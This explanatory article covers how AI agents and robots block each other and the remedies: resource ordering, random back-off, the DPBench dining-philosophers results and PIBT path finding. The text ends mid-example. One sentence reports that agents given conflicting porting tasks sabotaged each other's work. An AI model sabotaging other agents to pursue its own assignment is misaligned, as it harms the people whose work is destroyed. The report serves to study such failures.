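# Remedies for gridlock among AI agents: coordination protocols, shared-state broadcast and conflict-resolution rules

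## How agents sharing an environment end up blocking each other

Gridlock among AI agents is a state in which several agents in one environment stop making joint progress because their plans block or undo one another. This can happen even when each agent's plan is sensible on its own. An agent here is either a robot or a program built on a large language model (LLM) that works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and making changes. Firms now routinely run such programs side by side. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on keeping parallel agents from spoiling each other's work, lists several products that do this, including one from Moonshot AI that coordinates up to a hundred agents on a single job. The agents' shared state is whatever they can all read or change, such as files, a database, a server cluster or a warehouse floor.

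This problem is older than language models. Early operating systems had to share a few disks and printers among many programs, and much of the vocabulary below and several of the remedies come from that work.

### Deadlock, livelock and mutual overwriting

In a deadlock, every agent in a group waits for something that another member holds, so none can move. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) describes a case with two programs. The first needs a file on disk and stops until the disk is free. The second controls the only channel to the disk and is waiting for the first to finish updating a file they share. Neither has requested more than the machine can provide. An operator could take the channel away from the second program, but that may lose the program's work if it is halfway through a file.

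In livelock, the agents keep acting, but each action cancels or invalidates another's, so nothing gets finished. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra describes an early example in *Hierarchical Ordering of Sequential Processes*. Suppose two programs, A and B, share a printer and a counter that starts at 0. To claim the printer, a program adds 1 to the counter, and it prints only if its addition took the counter from 0 to 1. Otherwise it subtracts its 1 and tries again. This keeps the two from printing at the same time, but it can also keep both from printing at all. Suppose B tries while A is printing, which raises the counter to 2. A finishes and subtracts its 1, then adds 1 again to claim another turn. The counter is back at 2, so A must back off. Before it does, B subtracts its 1 and tries again, which also brings the counter back to 2. The programs can continue like this forever, moving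 the counter between 1 and 2 while the printer stands idle. Dijkstra calls this "After you"-"After you" blocking.

In mutual overwriting, each agent finishes its job without waiting, but the finished pieces destroy or disable one another. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two developers who each give an agent a request. One wants a sorted list to ignore capitalization, and the other wants an option to sort in descending order. Both agents rewrite the same sorting command. Each version works by itself, but the two conflict when combined, even though one command could have done both jobs.

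In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini (2026) describes setting 16 copies of the model Claude to write a compiler. While there were many separate failing tests, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one giant task, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, and having 16 agents did not help. The problem also occurs outside experiments. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) reproduces a lost update, in which one write silently wipes out another, in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow.

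Better models block each other less, but often because they avoid working on the same files. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers had swarms of agents build a text-based game for 12 hours. In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests (proposals to add a finished change to the common code) and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but both closed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs accepted, mainly because they rarely touched files that others were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and kept getting their changes accepted. All of these swarms had a common goal, but when the researchers told three agents to move one program into three different languages, the agents resorted to sabotage.

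### Four conditions for a deadlock

Deadlock is the best understood of the three forms. Coffman and colleagues showed that it arises only when four conditions hold together:

1. Mutual exclusion: only one agent at a time can use a resource.
2. Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
3. No forced removal: nobody can take a resource from an agent that has not finished with it.
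4. Circular wait: there is a closed chain of agents in which each holds something that the next one is requesting.

Four cars on the four sides of a city block can deadlock, each stuck at a corner behind the next. The jam meets all four conditions for deadlock: two cars cannot occupy the same space, no car can give up its space before it gets the next one, nobody is there to lift a car out, and the cars wait on each other in a ring. A tow truck would end the jam by removing only the third condition.

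Ruling out any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, so a designer can aim a remedy at any of them, though some are harder to remove than others. Many resources need mutual exclusion, since two programs can safely share a file only while neither is changing it. Coding agents often avoid this constraint by working on separate copies of the project, but the conflict can return when somebody merges the copies, and Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can copy a live server cluster and merge it back.

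To remove hold and wait, each agent must request everything it needs at the start and begin only when it has it all. Resources may then sit unused for long periods. This rule also requires an agent to know its needs in advance, and an LLM agent often works out its plan as it goes. The third condition, no preemption, can be removed by requiring an agent that is refused a resource to release what it already holds and ask again. Coffman and colleagues consider this convenient only where the system can easily save a resource's state and restore it later.

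Circular wait has perhaps the neatest remedy, which is to put all resources in one fixed order and let agents request them only in that order. A circular wait would require at least one agent to request a resource that comes earlier in the order than one it already holds, which the rule forbids. IBM's OS/360 operating system used this method when it started the steps of a job, acquiring storage, devices and data sets in a fixed sequence. Deadlocks were still possible because running tasks could request resources through another facility that did not enforce the order.

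The list covers only deadlock. Dijkstra's two programs still get stuck, even though neither holds the printer while waiting for it. A rule that makes agents release what they hold and try again can turn a deadlock into a livelock if they all do so at the same time.

### The dining philosophers and the wait-for graph

In Dijkstra's best-known illustration, five philosophers sit at a round table and alternate between thinking and eating. Their spaghetti takes two forks to eat, and there is one fork between each pair of neighbours. Suppose every philosopher follows the same program: take the left fork, take the right fork, eat, put both down. Two neighbours can't eat at the same time, as intended, but if all five take their left forks before anyone takes a right one, each waits forever for a neighbour's fork and they all starve.

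A wait-for graph makes the danger visible. It has a point for each agent and an arrow from each waiting agent to the one that holds what it wants. Number the philosophers P0 to P4, so that each one's right-hand neighbour has the next number and P4's is P0. All five get hungry at once. P0, P1, P2 and P3 have picked up their left forks, and P4 is still reaching:

```
Four forks taken:   P0 → P1 → P2 → P3      P4

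Five forks taken:   P0 → P1 → P2 → P3 → P4
                    ↑                   │
                    └───────────────────┘
```

In the first line, P0 waits for P1, P1 for P2 and P2 for P3. P3 needs the fork between itself and P4, which is still on the table. If P3 picks it up first, P3 eats and puts down both forks, then P2 can eat, and the queue clears. If P4 picks it up first, P3 has to wait for P4. P4 has to wait for P0, which holds the fork on P4's right, so the last arrow runs back to P0. Every philosopher then holds one fork, and the program lets nobody put a fork down before eating, so nobody can eat. The outcome depends on whether P3 or P4 reaches the fork slightly sooner, so such faults can stay hidden through a lot of testing.

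Coffman and colleagues draw the same information as a graph with the resources as points. If there is only one of each resource and the first three conditions hold, a deadlock exists exactly when the graph contains a closed loop, so a supervising program can detect deadlock by looking for loops. If a resource comes in several identical copies, a loop shows only that deadlock is possible, because an agent outside the loop may release a copy.

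In the dining philosophers problem, deadlock arises because five identical programs do the same thing at the same moment. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested LLM agents on this problem, and the models deadlocked in 25% to 90% of episodes when all five agents acted at once. Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices in ordinary work. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that came online together gave their branch of the code the same name.

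### Why language-model agents make it worse

An LLM agent repeatedly reads part of the shared state, reasons about it, and acts through a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or edit a file. Everything it reads is added to the end of its context, the text the model works from at each step. Older text normally stays unchanged, partly so that the system can reuse earlier computation. If a value changes after an agent reads it, the old value remains in the context, and the agent will keep planning from it unless it reads the value again or receives a message about the change.

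Khan gives the example of a travel agent program that reads a trip date of 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile, the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The program books a flight for the 14th, even though no component has malfunctioned.

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested how three models handle outdated readings, using 40 questions about a set of documents. They planted a false fact in the documents, let the agent read it, then immediately restored the true text. The agents could reread the documents using their tools, but they received no warning of the change and answered only 15, 20 and 24 questions correctly. All three models got all 40 right when no false fact was planted. The researchers chose facts that were likely to change the answer, so these scores show how much a stale reading hurts accuracy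 when it matters, not how common such readings are. Rereading may not be enough either. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) deals with agents whose readings are up to date but whose plans are still based on the old ones.

Two agents acting on stale readings can clash without either noticing. Lyu and colleagues recorded such a clash on a live server cluster. Agent A had to find every service running a faulty software image and repair it. Agent B had to prepare a trial copy of one service, using whatever image that service had. A listed the services before the copy existed. B read the faulty image at 4.5 seconds and created its copy at 6.1 seconds, and A repaired the original at 8.2 seconds. Both reported success, but the copy was left running the faulty image that A had been removing. This would not have happened if either agent had finished before the other started. The agents never wrote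 to the same object, so a rule against touching each other's files would not have prevented the clash.

Databases have long faced clashes like this, but the gap between a transaction's reads and writes is usually tiny. Suppose other agents change a piece of shared data once every ten minutes on average, at random moments. A transaction that takes five milliseconds has about one chance in 120,000 of acting on an outdated reading. For an agent that reasons for five minutes between reading and writing, the chance is 39%. Real gaps vary widely. Anthropic reports that the median turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. A turn can contain many reads and writes, so the gap is often shorter than the turn, but an agent can still base an edit at the end of a turn on something it read at the start.

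Agents also read far more than they use. They search whole repositories and list entire clusters, so more changes might affect them. Any remedy that makes other agents wait holds them up through minutes of reasoning, and any that makes an agent start over discards that reasoning. Some actions, such as sending a payment or an email, cannot be undone.

### The remedies and how to measure them

The remedies differ in how much the agents have to communicate. Agents that all follow the same tie-breaking or right-of-way rule may not need to exchange any messages. Dividing the work in advance takes some communication at the start and little afterwards. With a lock (an exclusive right to a resource until its holder releases it) or a version check (which rejects a write if the data changed after the agent read it), each agent interacts only with the shared resource. With broadcast, agents send every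 change or intention to everyone, and negotiation adds replies, sometimes over several rounds. Any of these remedies can be combined with repair after a clash, which may take anything from an automatic undo to a full settlement between the agents.

Four measures recur in the tests. One is the deadlock rate, the share of trials that end in deadlock, but experimenters count deadlocks differently. Hasan and BusiReddyGari count an episode if at any point every fork is taken and no agent has two, or if the group misses its target number of meals within 30 turns. Their figure therefore includes some episodes in which the agents delayed but did not deadlock. Lyu and colleagues count the number of deadlocks in each trial, which can be more than one.

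Joint success is the share of trials in which the combined result satisfies every agent's task, a much stricter test than asking each agent whether it is done. Mediratta and colleagues gave two Claude Opus 4.8 agents, unaware of each other, pairs of tasks that required competing changes to the same code. The agents generally passed their own tests but reached joint success only 16% of the time. A single agent given both tasks reached 62%, so most of the shortfall comes from dividing the tasks between two agents and the rest from the difficulty of the code.

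Speed here is relative to the same agents working one at a time. Working in turn already avoids clashes, so a remedy that is no faster gains nothing from running agents in parallel. A faster run is also of little use unless all the agents' tasks succeed. On ten pairs of tasks that Lyu and colleagues designed to collide, agents with no coordination ran about 1.5 times as fast as agents working one at a time, but left a correct result in 13% of trials.

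The last measure is token cost, the amount of text the models read and write, counted in the word fragments that providers usually charge for. Messages, repeated readings and restarted work all add to it, so agents using a remedy can finish sooner than agents taking turns and still use more tokens.

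## Ordering, asymmetry and random waiting as tie-breakers

Agents can follow a tie-breaking rule without exchanging messages. The rule may fix the order in which agents take resources, or it may make two agents that need the same resource behave differently, by instruction or by chance.

### A fixed order of resources

The most dependable of these rules is to request resources in a fixed order. This prevents circular wait, and the proof takes only a few lines. In Temple University's *CIS 307* course notes on operating systems, each resource has a number, and an agent may not request a resource with a lower number than one it already holds.

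Suppose n agents were in a circular wait. Agent 1 holds resource r₁ and waits for r₂, agent 2 holds r₂ and waits for r₃, and so on up to agent n, which holds rₙ and waits for r₁. If all of them obeyed the rule, each is waiting for a higher number than the one it holds:

```
r₁ < r₂ < r₃ < … < rₙ < r₁
```

No number is smaller than itself, so the circle cannot exist. This holds for any number of agents, running at any speed.

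If the forks at the philosophers' table are numbered 0 to 4, with fork 0 on P0's left and fork 1 on its right, then P0, P1, P2 and P3 still reach left first. The fixed order changes only P4, which has fork 4 on its left and fork 0 on its right and so must reach right first. When all five get hungry together, P0 and P4 both reach for fork 0. If P0 gets it, P4 waits with empty hands, which leaves fork 4 on the table for P3 to pick up and eat.

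Lecture slides from the University of Illinois illustrate the same rule with the caption "One philosopher can eat!" This guarantees progress but not speed. While P3 eats, P2 waits for P3, P1 for P2, P0 for P1 and P4 for P0. If a meal takes five minutes and everyone eats once, the last philosopher finishes after 25 minutes, the same as if they had eaten one at a time. Slides from Chalmers University in Sweden analyse a general version in which the forks have colours and agents take them in a fixed colour order. A chain of waiting agents can be as long as the number of colours, and the worst-case wait grows exponentially with that number, because each agent in the chain may have to wait for several others.

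The rule suits programs that know their needs before they start. Havender's *Avoiding deadlock in multitasking systems* describes one such program, the OS/360 job initiator. An LLM agent may discover halfway through an edit that it needs a file from earlier in the order. It then has to release what it holds and reacquire everything in order, and by then another agent may have changed the files it was working on.

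### Giving neighbours different habits

Philosophers in a ring can avoid deadlock without numbered forks if at least one always reaches left first and at least one always reaches right first. At least one right-first philosopher then has a left-first neighbour on the right. Both reach first for the fork between them, and the one who doesn't get it holds no fork. A deadlock in a ring requires every philosopher to hold exactly one fork, so it cannot happen.

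Reversing one philosopher's reaching order meets this condition, but alternating the order around the table lets more of them eat at once. Under the odd-even rule, even-numbered philosophers reach right first and odd-numbered ones reach left first. Suppose the lower number wins whenever two reach for the same fork. P2 and P4 eat first, then P0 and P3, then P1, and everyone has finished after 15 minutes instead of 25. No rule could be faster, because only two philosophers can eat at a time with five forks.

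The odd-even rule still requires someone to assign the roles. In lecture notes, the computer scientist Philippas Tsigas describes the rule as colouring the ring black and white, and points out that the system must redo the colouring when philosophers leave or join. This is little work for a fixed crew of robots, where each can also have a permanent priority, but more work for software agents that start and stop all day.

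### Letting chance decide

Identical agents without roles face a problem that no deterministic program can solve. Lehmann and Rabin (1981), in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, considered dining philosophers that all run the same program from the same starting state, with no central memory and no randomness. If they take turns, one small step each, they all do the same thing in each round and end it in the same state. One philosopher could then hold two forks only if all of them did, and there aren't enough forks for that, so nobody ever eats. The philosophers may be stuck holding one fork each, or they may keep picking forks up and putting them down in step, which is a livelock.

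Lehmann and Rabin's way out is to give each philosopher a coin:

1. Toss the coin to choose left or right.
2. Wait until that fork is free and take it.
3. If the other fork is free, take it and eat.
4. If it is not, put the first fork down and go back to step 1.

Eventually, some philosopher will toss for the left fork first while its right-hand neighbour tosses for the right. Neither then starts with the fork between them, so it is likely to be free when one of them looks for a second fork. Lehmann and Rabin proved that, with probability one, somebody gets to eat, even if an opponent who has seen every past toss decides who moves next. A particular philosopher can still go hungry forever under this version, but their longer version prevents this.

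A guarantee of progress "with probability one" doesn't limit how long that progress takes. *Randomised Dining Philosophers*, a case study for PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic systems, cites a bound by Lynch, Saias and Segala. If every hungry philosopher gets to take a step at least once per time unit, the chance that somebody eats within 13 units is at least 1/8. Applying the bound repeatedly shows that 35 such stretches, or 455 time units, are enough to be 99% sure of a meal. This is a worst case, and ordinary runs should be far quicker, but an LLM agent may need many seconds for each step.

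The method also depends on the ring. In *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, Herescu and Palamidessi (2001) showed that Lehmann and Rabin's algorithms stop working when agents and resources can be connected in any pattern, as agents and files are in a software project. In their replacement, the philosophers assign random priorities to the forks, which restores something like a numbered order without anyone setting it in advance.

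### The chance of deadlock on the first move

A coin helps only if it is reasonably fair. Suppose N philosophers all grab a fork at the same moment, and each independently grabs left with probability p and right otherwise. The chance that all of them grab left is p multiplied by itself N times, and the chance that all grab right is the same with 1 − p. In either case everyone ends up with one fork. In any mixture, two neighbours reach for the same fork and one gets nothing, so there is no deadlock yet. The two bad outcomes cannot both happen, so their chances add up:

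```
P(deadlock on the first move) = p^N + (1 − p)^N
```

| | 5 philosophers | 10 philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 6.25% | 0.2% |
| p = 0.9 | 59.0% | 34.9% |

A shared preference makes deadlock much more likely than random choice does. If five philosophers each reach for the same side first 90% of the time, an immediate deadlock is about nine times as likely as if each flipped a fair coin.

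The formula leaves out waiting. If each philosopher also had a 20% chance of doing nothing on the first move, the 59% would fall to 19%. It also leaves out later moves, which can raise or lower the risk. An agent that got nothing on the first move may take the last free fork on the second and close the ring. Every meal also puts forks back on the table, which creates another chance of deadlock. With a fair coin, ten fresh starts would produce at least one deadlock 48% of the time. But agents that put forks down can also reopen the ring.

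### What DPBench found

Hasan and BusiReddyGari built DPBench to test how language models behave at this table without a rule. Each philosopher is a copy of the same model. At every step it sees only its own state and its two forks, and it can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release whatever it holds, or wait. The prompt explains what a deadlock is and asks the agents to avoid one, eat as many meals as possible and share them fairly. After a meal, the forks return to the table automatically and the philosopher is hungry again. An episode lasts up to 30 steps. In one condition all five agents choose at once from the same snapshot of the table, and in the other they act one at a time and see what has changed.

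The table gives the deadlock rates for five agents that cannot send messages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Player | Episodes per condition | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11.2–46.9) | 0% (0–16.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34.2–74.2) | 60% (38.7–78.1) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48.1–85.5) | 25% (11.2–46.9) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% (59.1–88.2) | 0% (0–11.4) |
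| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0% (0–11.4) |
| Random moves | 30 | 13.3% (5.3–29.7) | 0% (0–11.4) |

When all agents moved at once, four of the five models deadlocked clearly more often than random players. The fifth, GPT-5.2, may not have, since its interval overlaps the one for random play. It also ate more, with 0.446 group meals per step against 0.303 for random play, but this rate counts only the steps before an episode ends, so it overstates the performance of a group that eats well and then deadlocks.

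Taking turns should make coordination easier, and it removed the deadlocks for three of the models. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than before, and Grok 4.1 still failed a quarter of the time. The researchers attribute this to these two models' stronger tendency to wait when acting in turn. They think a prompt that discourages waiting would probably lower both models' failure rates.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the conditions, testing most of the changes only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. All the results below are for agents that move at the same time.

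| Change for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Deadlock rate | Group meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74.4–96.5) | 0.146 |
| Prompt without any stated goal | 100% (83.9–100) | 0 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.585 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two at times | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.275 |
| Odd-even rule | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.733 |
| One round of messages | 86.7% (70.3–94.7) | 0.141 |
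| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16.1) | 0.557 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% (0.9–23.6) | 0.532 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% (3.5–25.6) | 1.111 |

Neither of the two prompts with an explicit tie-breaking rule led to a deadlock. Agents told to wait at times ate slightly less than random players, while the odd-even rule produced more than two and a half times as many meals. The study's theory-of-mind prompt, which was about predicting neighbours, avoided deadlock nearly as well. But it also told agents to consider waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, so the improvement may be due more to that hint than to any skill at predicting other agents.

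DPBench calls its odd-even prompt "resource ordering", but the prompt numbers the philosophers, not the forks, so the study has no direct test of a global order. Under this prompt, Gemini's agents produced the same number of meals and the same fairness score in all 20 episodes, so they seem to have followed the rule exactly. The rule prevented deadlock, but DPBench gives a disputed fork to the philosopher with the lower number, and this tie-break starved two of the five philosophers. Working through 30 steps by hand under both rules gives P2 ten meals, P0 and P4 six each, and P1 and P3 none. That makes 22 meals, or 0.733 per step, and a fairness score of 0.409, both of which match the published figures.

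The message results depend largely on timing. With a single round, an agent sends its message along with its move, so its neighbours read "I will grab my left fork" after it has already done so. In an early version of the study, from February 2026, agents also did what they had announced only 29% to 44% of the time, and one round of messages raised GPT-5.2's deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. Hasan and BusiReddyGari concluded then that communication did not solve the problem. In later tests, agents exchanged several rounds of messages before anyone moved, and the deadlocks almost disappeared. However, each step then took several model calls per agent, and the odd-even rule produced more meals without any messages. Negotiation is harder in coding tasks, where agents have more to agree on than which fork to take.

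Giving Gemini's agents a record of their last three or five steps made no detectable difference. They still deadlocked in 85% of episodes with the three-step record and 90% with the five-step record.

The first-move formula predicts a drop with ten agents, but a much smaller one than the drop from 90% to 10%. If 90% of five-agent tables deadlocked on the first move, the formula would give 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for ten. Gemini's agents must have behaved differently at the larger table, or the later moves must have had a large effect.

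Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also had the most room to improve, so the same prompts might help less with a model that already deadlocks rarely, and might not suit one that tends to wait.

Newer models do not all do better. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, ran 30 five-agent episodes for each of several models, this time with the agents acting one at a time in a shuffled order. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The agents could see each fork's number, so they could have prevented every deadlock by all following a fixed order, but nobody told them to. These rates are not directly comparable with DPBench's because the episodes lasted only five rounds and the moves were different.

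Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of these episodes, but its philosophers never ate, so the group was still in gridlock. The model nevertheless earned an average reward of 0.83, close to the best score, because the scoring gave a full point for avoiding deadlock whether or not anyone ate. The researchers also used this score to train another model, Qwen3-14B. After training, it deadlocked in 90% of episodes, up from 87%, and its philosophers ate less. A single training run is weak evidence about training in general.

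### Why copies of one model act alike

People at a crowded table differ in their habits and in how quickly they react, which breaks many ties by accident. Copies of one language model vary much less. Anthropic describes individual agents as "low variance" because they differ only in their underlying model, the software around it and their context, and when these are similar, the agents tend to act alike even when they have many options. The 18 of 30 agents that gave their branches the same name all picked "mvp-game-loop", though they could have used almost any name. In a separate writing exercise with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

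Models usually choose each word with some randomness, as they did in DPBench, but this has little effect when a model strongly prefers one option. Knowing about deadlock does not necessarily help either. In one DPBench episode, three copies of GPT-5.2 each saw that both their forks were free and decided that a consistent order would be sensible. All three took the right fork first and deadlocked. An order prevents deadlock when every philosopher ranks the forks the same way, but "right first" names a different fork for each of them.

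Creating the difference outside the model is therefore safer. The program that launches the agents can give each one a number and tell it what to do with that number, or it can make the random choice itself instead of asking the model to. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiment, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude. But a company that starts thirty copies of one model on one project has created conditions close to those of the experiment.

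### Random back-off and the flooded queue

Similar habits can overload a resource that never deadlocks. In another Anthropic experiment, agents had to submit jobs through a shared queue with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon wrote background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests led to 117 accepted jobs. Retrying immediately makes sense for one agent, but when all of them do it, the queue fills up with requests it can't accept.

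The standard remedy is exponential back-off. An agent whose request fails waits for a random time before trying again, and the maximum wait doubles with each failure, for example from one second to two, then four, then eight. Agents that failed together would collide again after each wait if their waits were equal, and the randomness makes this less likely. If two agents draw from 2 time slots, then 4, then 8, the chance that they pick the same slot all three times is 1 in 64.

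Doubling the wait each time reduces the load, and the agents don't need to know how many others are waiting. A program that asks 30 times a second makes 108,000 requests in an hour. One that starts with a one-second wait and doubles it every time makes 12 if it always waits the full period. We can't tell from Anthropic's figures how many more jobs would have got through with back-off, because the limited bandwidth would have capped the number anyway, but back-off would have eliminated nearly all of the wasted requests.

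Back-off can be unfair, since an agent that has failed many times picks its random wait from a longer range, while a newcomer tries again within a second. It also rewards cheating: if most agents back off, one that keeps asking 30 times a second gets almost every turn. Back-off therefore works best when it is built into the surrounding software. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's second experiment, for example, applied it to failed model calls regardless of what the models were inclined to do. A shared queue can also enforce it by rejecting any agent that asks again too soon.

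## Right-of-way rules for robots in narrow spaces

A robot always occupies some floor space and keeps it until it moves on. Robots therefore can't avoid hold and wait, one of the four conditions for deadlock. When two robots meet in an aisle one robot wide, neither can proceed until one backs up, so they need a rule that decides which one does.

*LIVEPOINT* (Chen and Chandra, 2025) reviews three right-of-way rules that researchers have tried on robots. Robots can keep to the right, but a fixed convention doesn't suit every layout. They can go in order of arrival, but this causes congestion when several arrive together. They can also bid for the right to go first, which requires extra messages. The paper's own method is for robots that would reach a doorway or crossing at the same moment. If the positions and speeds of two robots are nearly symmetrical, a small change of speed lets one through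 first. This method produced no collisions or deadlocks in simulated doorways and intersections. But a change of speed can't help two robots that already face each other in a narrow aisle, so a warehouse fleet also needs a rule that moves robots out of the way.

### Why the best joint plan is out of reach

Researchers study this problem as multi-agent path finding (MAPF). The floor is a grid, and time runs in steps. At each step, every robot moves to a neighbouring cell or stays where it is. Two robots may not occupy the same cell, and robots in neighbouring cells may not swap places, since they would have to drive through each other. A solution ends with every robot at its goal. Solutions are judged by either the robots' total travel time or the makespan, the time until the last robot has arrived.

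Finding a solution is fairly easy if robots can drive both ways between cells, because a known method takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the number of cells. Finding the best solution is NP-hard, so every known method can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019) point out in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* that even guaranteeing a makespan (the time until all robots reach their goals) within a third of the shortest is about as hard.

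A robot on a grid has up to five options at each step, so ten robots have nearly ten million joint moves and a hundred have about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Good planners skip most of these, but planning time still rises steeply with the number of robots. Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, ran an optimal planner on an empty 32-by-32 grid, and it took an average of 1 millisecond for 10 robots and 13 seconds for 70. Warehouse robots also get a new destination whenever they finish a trip, so even an optimal plan soon goes out of date. For both reasons, planners for large fleets use heuristics instead of computing optimal plans.

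### Priority inheritance with backtracking

The heuristic that Okumura and colleagues introduced, priority inheritance with backtracking (PIBT), plans only one step ahead:

1. Update the priorities. A robot that is not at its goal adds 1 to its priority. A robot at its goal drops back to a fraction below 1, and this fraction is different for each robot, so no two robots tie.
2. Take the highest-ranked robot that has no move yet. List its own cell and the neighbouring cells, with the nearest to its goal first. If two are equally near, an empty cell comes before an occupied one.
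3. Reserve the first cell on the list that no other robot has reserved.
4. If a robot without a move is standing there, that robot must choose next. It inherits the priority of the robot pushing it, and it may not move into the pusher's cell, since that would be a swap.
5. If the pushed robot finds a cell, both moves stand. If it has nowhere to go, it stays put, and the pusher tries the next cell on its own list. This is the backtracking.
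6. Go back to step 2 until every robot has a move, then move them all at once.

A pushed robot can push another, so the inherited priority may pass down a long chain of robots, and a failure may pass back up the chain.

Priority inheritance comes from the scheduling of computer programs. A low-priority program may hold a resource that a high-priority program needs, while a medium-priority program keeps the low-priority one from finishing. Temporarily giving the low-priority program the higher rank stops the medium-priority one from delaying it.

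The method needs little computation because it plans only one move for each robot at each step. In a later, longer version of their paper, Okumura and colleagues report planning for 1,000 simulated robots on a map of 43,151 cells in at most five seconds on a laptop. The average cost was less than 1.5 times the optimum.

### Three robots in a corridor

Suppose a corridor has four cells in a row and one side cell, cell 5, which opens off cell 3:

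```
1 ── 2 ── 3 ── 4
          │
          5
```

Robot A is going to cell 3, B to cell 2 and C to cell 4. At the start, A has the highest priority, then B, then C.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | C | | B | |
| After step 1 | | A | C | B | |
| After step 2 | | | A | B | C |
| After step 3 | | A | B | | C |
| After step 4 | A | B | C | | |

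In step 1, A requests cell 2, where C is standing. C inherits A's priority, so it chooses before B and takes cell 3. B was also heading for cell 3 and has to wait. Without inheritance, B would have chosen second and taken cell 3, and C would have been trapped with A about to enter its cell.

In step 2, A requests cell 3. C tries to move on to cell 4 and pushes B, but B is at a dead end whose only exit is C's cell. The push fails, so C backtracks and takes cell 5 instead. A then moves into cell 3, its goal.

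A's priority now drops to the bottom, which puts B first. In step 3, B requests cell 3 and pushes A off its goal into cell 2. In step 4, B pushes A back to cell 1 and reaches its own goal. C comes out of the side cell and will reach cell 4 in step 5. Every robot gets to its goal, but A has already had to leave its own.

### What PIBT guarantees

Okumura and colleagues proved that every robot reaches its goal if every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop of at least three cells. Suppose the top-ranked robot requests an occupied neighbouring cell. A loop runs through that cell and the robot's own, so the robot it pushes can push the next one along the loop, and so on. Even if the loop is full, the last robot can move into the cell that the first is leaving, so the push can't fail. The top-ranked robot therefore gets one cell closer to its goal at every step. When it arrives, its priority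 drops and another robot takes the top rank.

This also limits how long each robot takes to reach its goal. With 50 robots on a floor where the two farthest cells are 100 moves apart, each robot arrives in at most 5,000 steps (50 × 100).

The four cars stuck around a city block could all move if they drove forward at the same moment, and the proof relies on rotations like this. Real robots may not be able to synchronise so exactly. Okumura and colleagues also give a version that forbids such rotations. It needs at least one empty cell and a map that stays connected after losing any one cell.

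Many floors don't meet the loop condition. The corridor above has no loops, and the robots reached their goals only because there happened to be enough room. If B had been going to cell 1, which is a dead end, it would have pushed A into that cell and waited in cell 2 forever. Okumura and colleagues tested PIBT on ten benchmark maps, almost none of which met the condition. *Deadlock-Free Method for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery Problem Using Priority Inheritance* (2022) extends the guarantee to maps with dead-end branches by giving robots temporary priorities that help them get out of a branch.

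PIBT does not guarantee that all the robots will be at their goals at the same time, so it may never solve MAPF as defined above. Deliveries don't usually require this, because a robot that has dropped off its load can move on. Okumura and colleagues rank robots with deliveries above idle ones, and prove that the robots will complete every delivery if the map meets the loop condition. An earlier method, token passing, needs at least as many spare parking cells as there are robots.

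Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) does not guarantee good routes. The top-ranked robot takes its shortest path even if this delays every other robot, and *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) notes that the resulting plans can be arbitrarily bad. PIBT also assumes that all robots move in step, though *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) adapts it to moves that take different amounts of time.

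### Pushed off the goal again and again

Lowering a robot's priority on arrival lets the next robot through, but it can also cause a livelock. The corridor is too cramped for all three robots to park at their goals, so this example removes C and continues from step 4, with A in cell 1 and B in cell 2. The program in this example breaks any remaining tie by choosing the lower-numbered cell.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
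|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 4 | A | **B** | | | |
| After step 5 | | A | B | | |
| After step 6 | | | **A** | B | |
| After step 7 | | A | B | | |
| After step 8 | A | **B** | | | |

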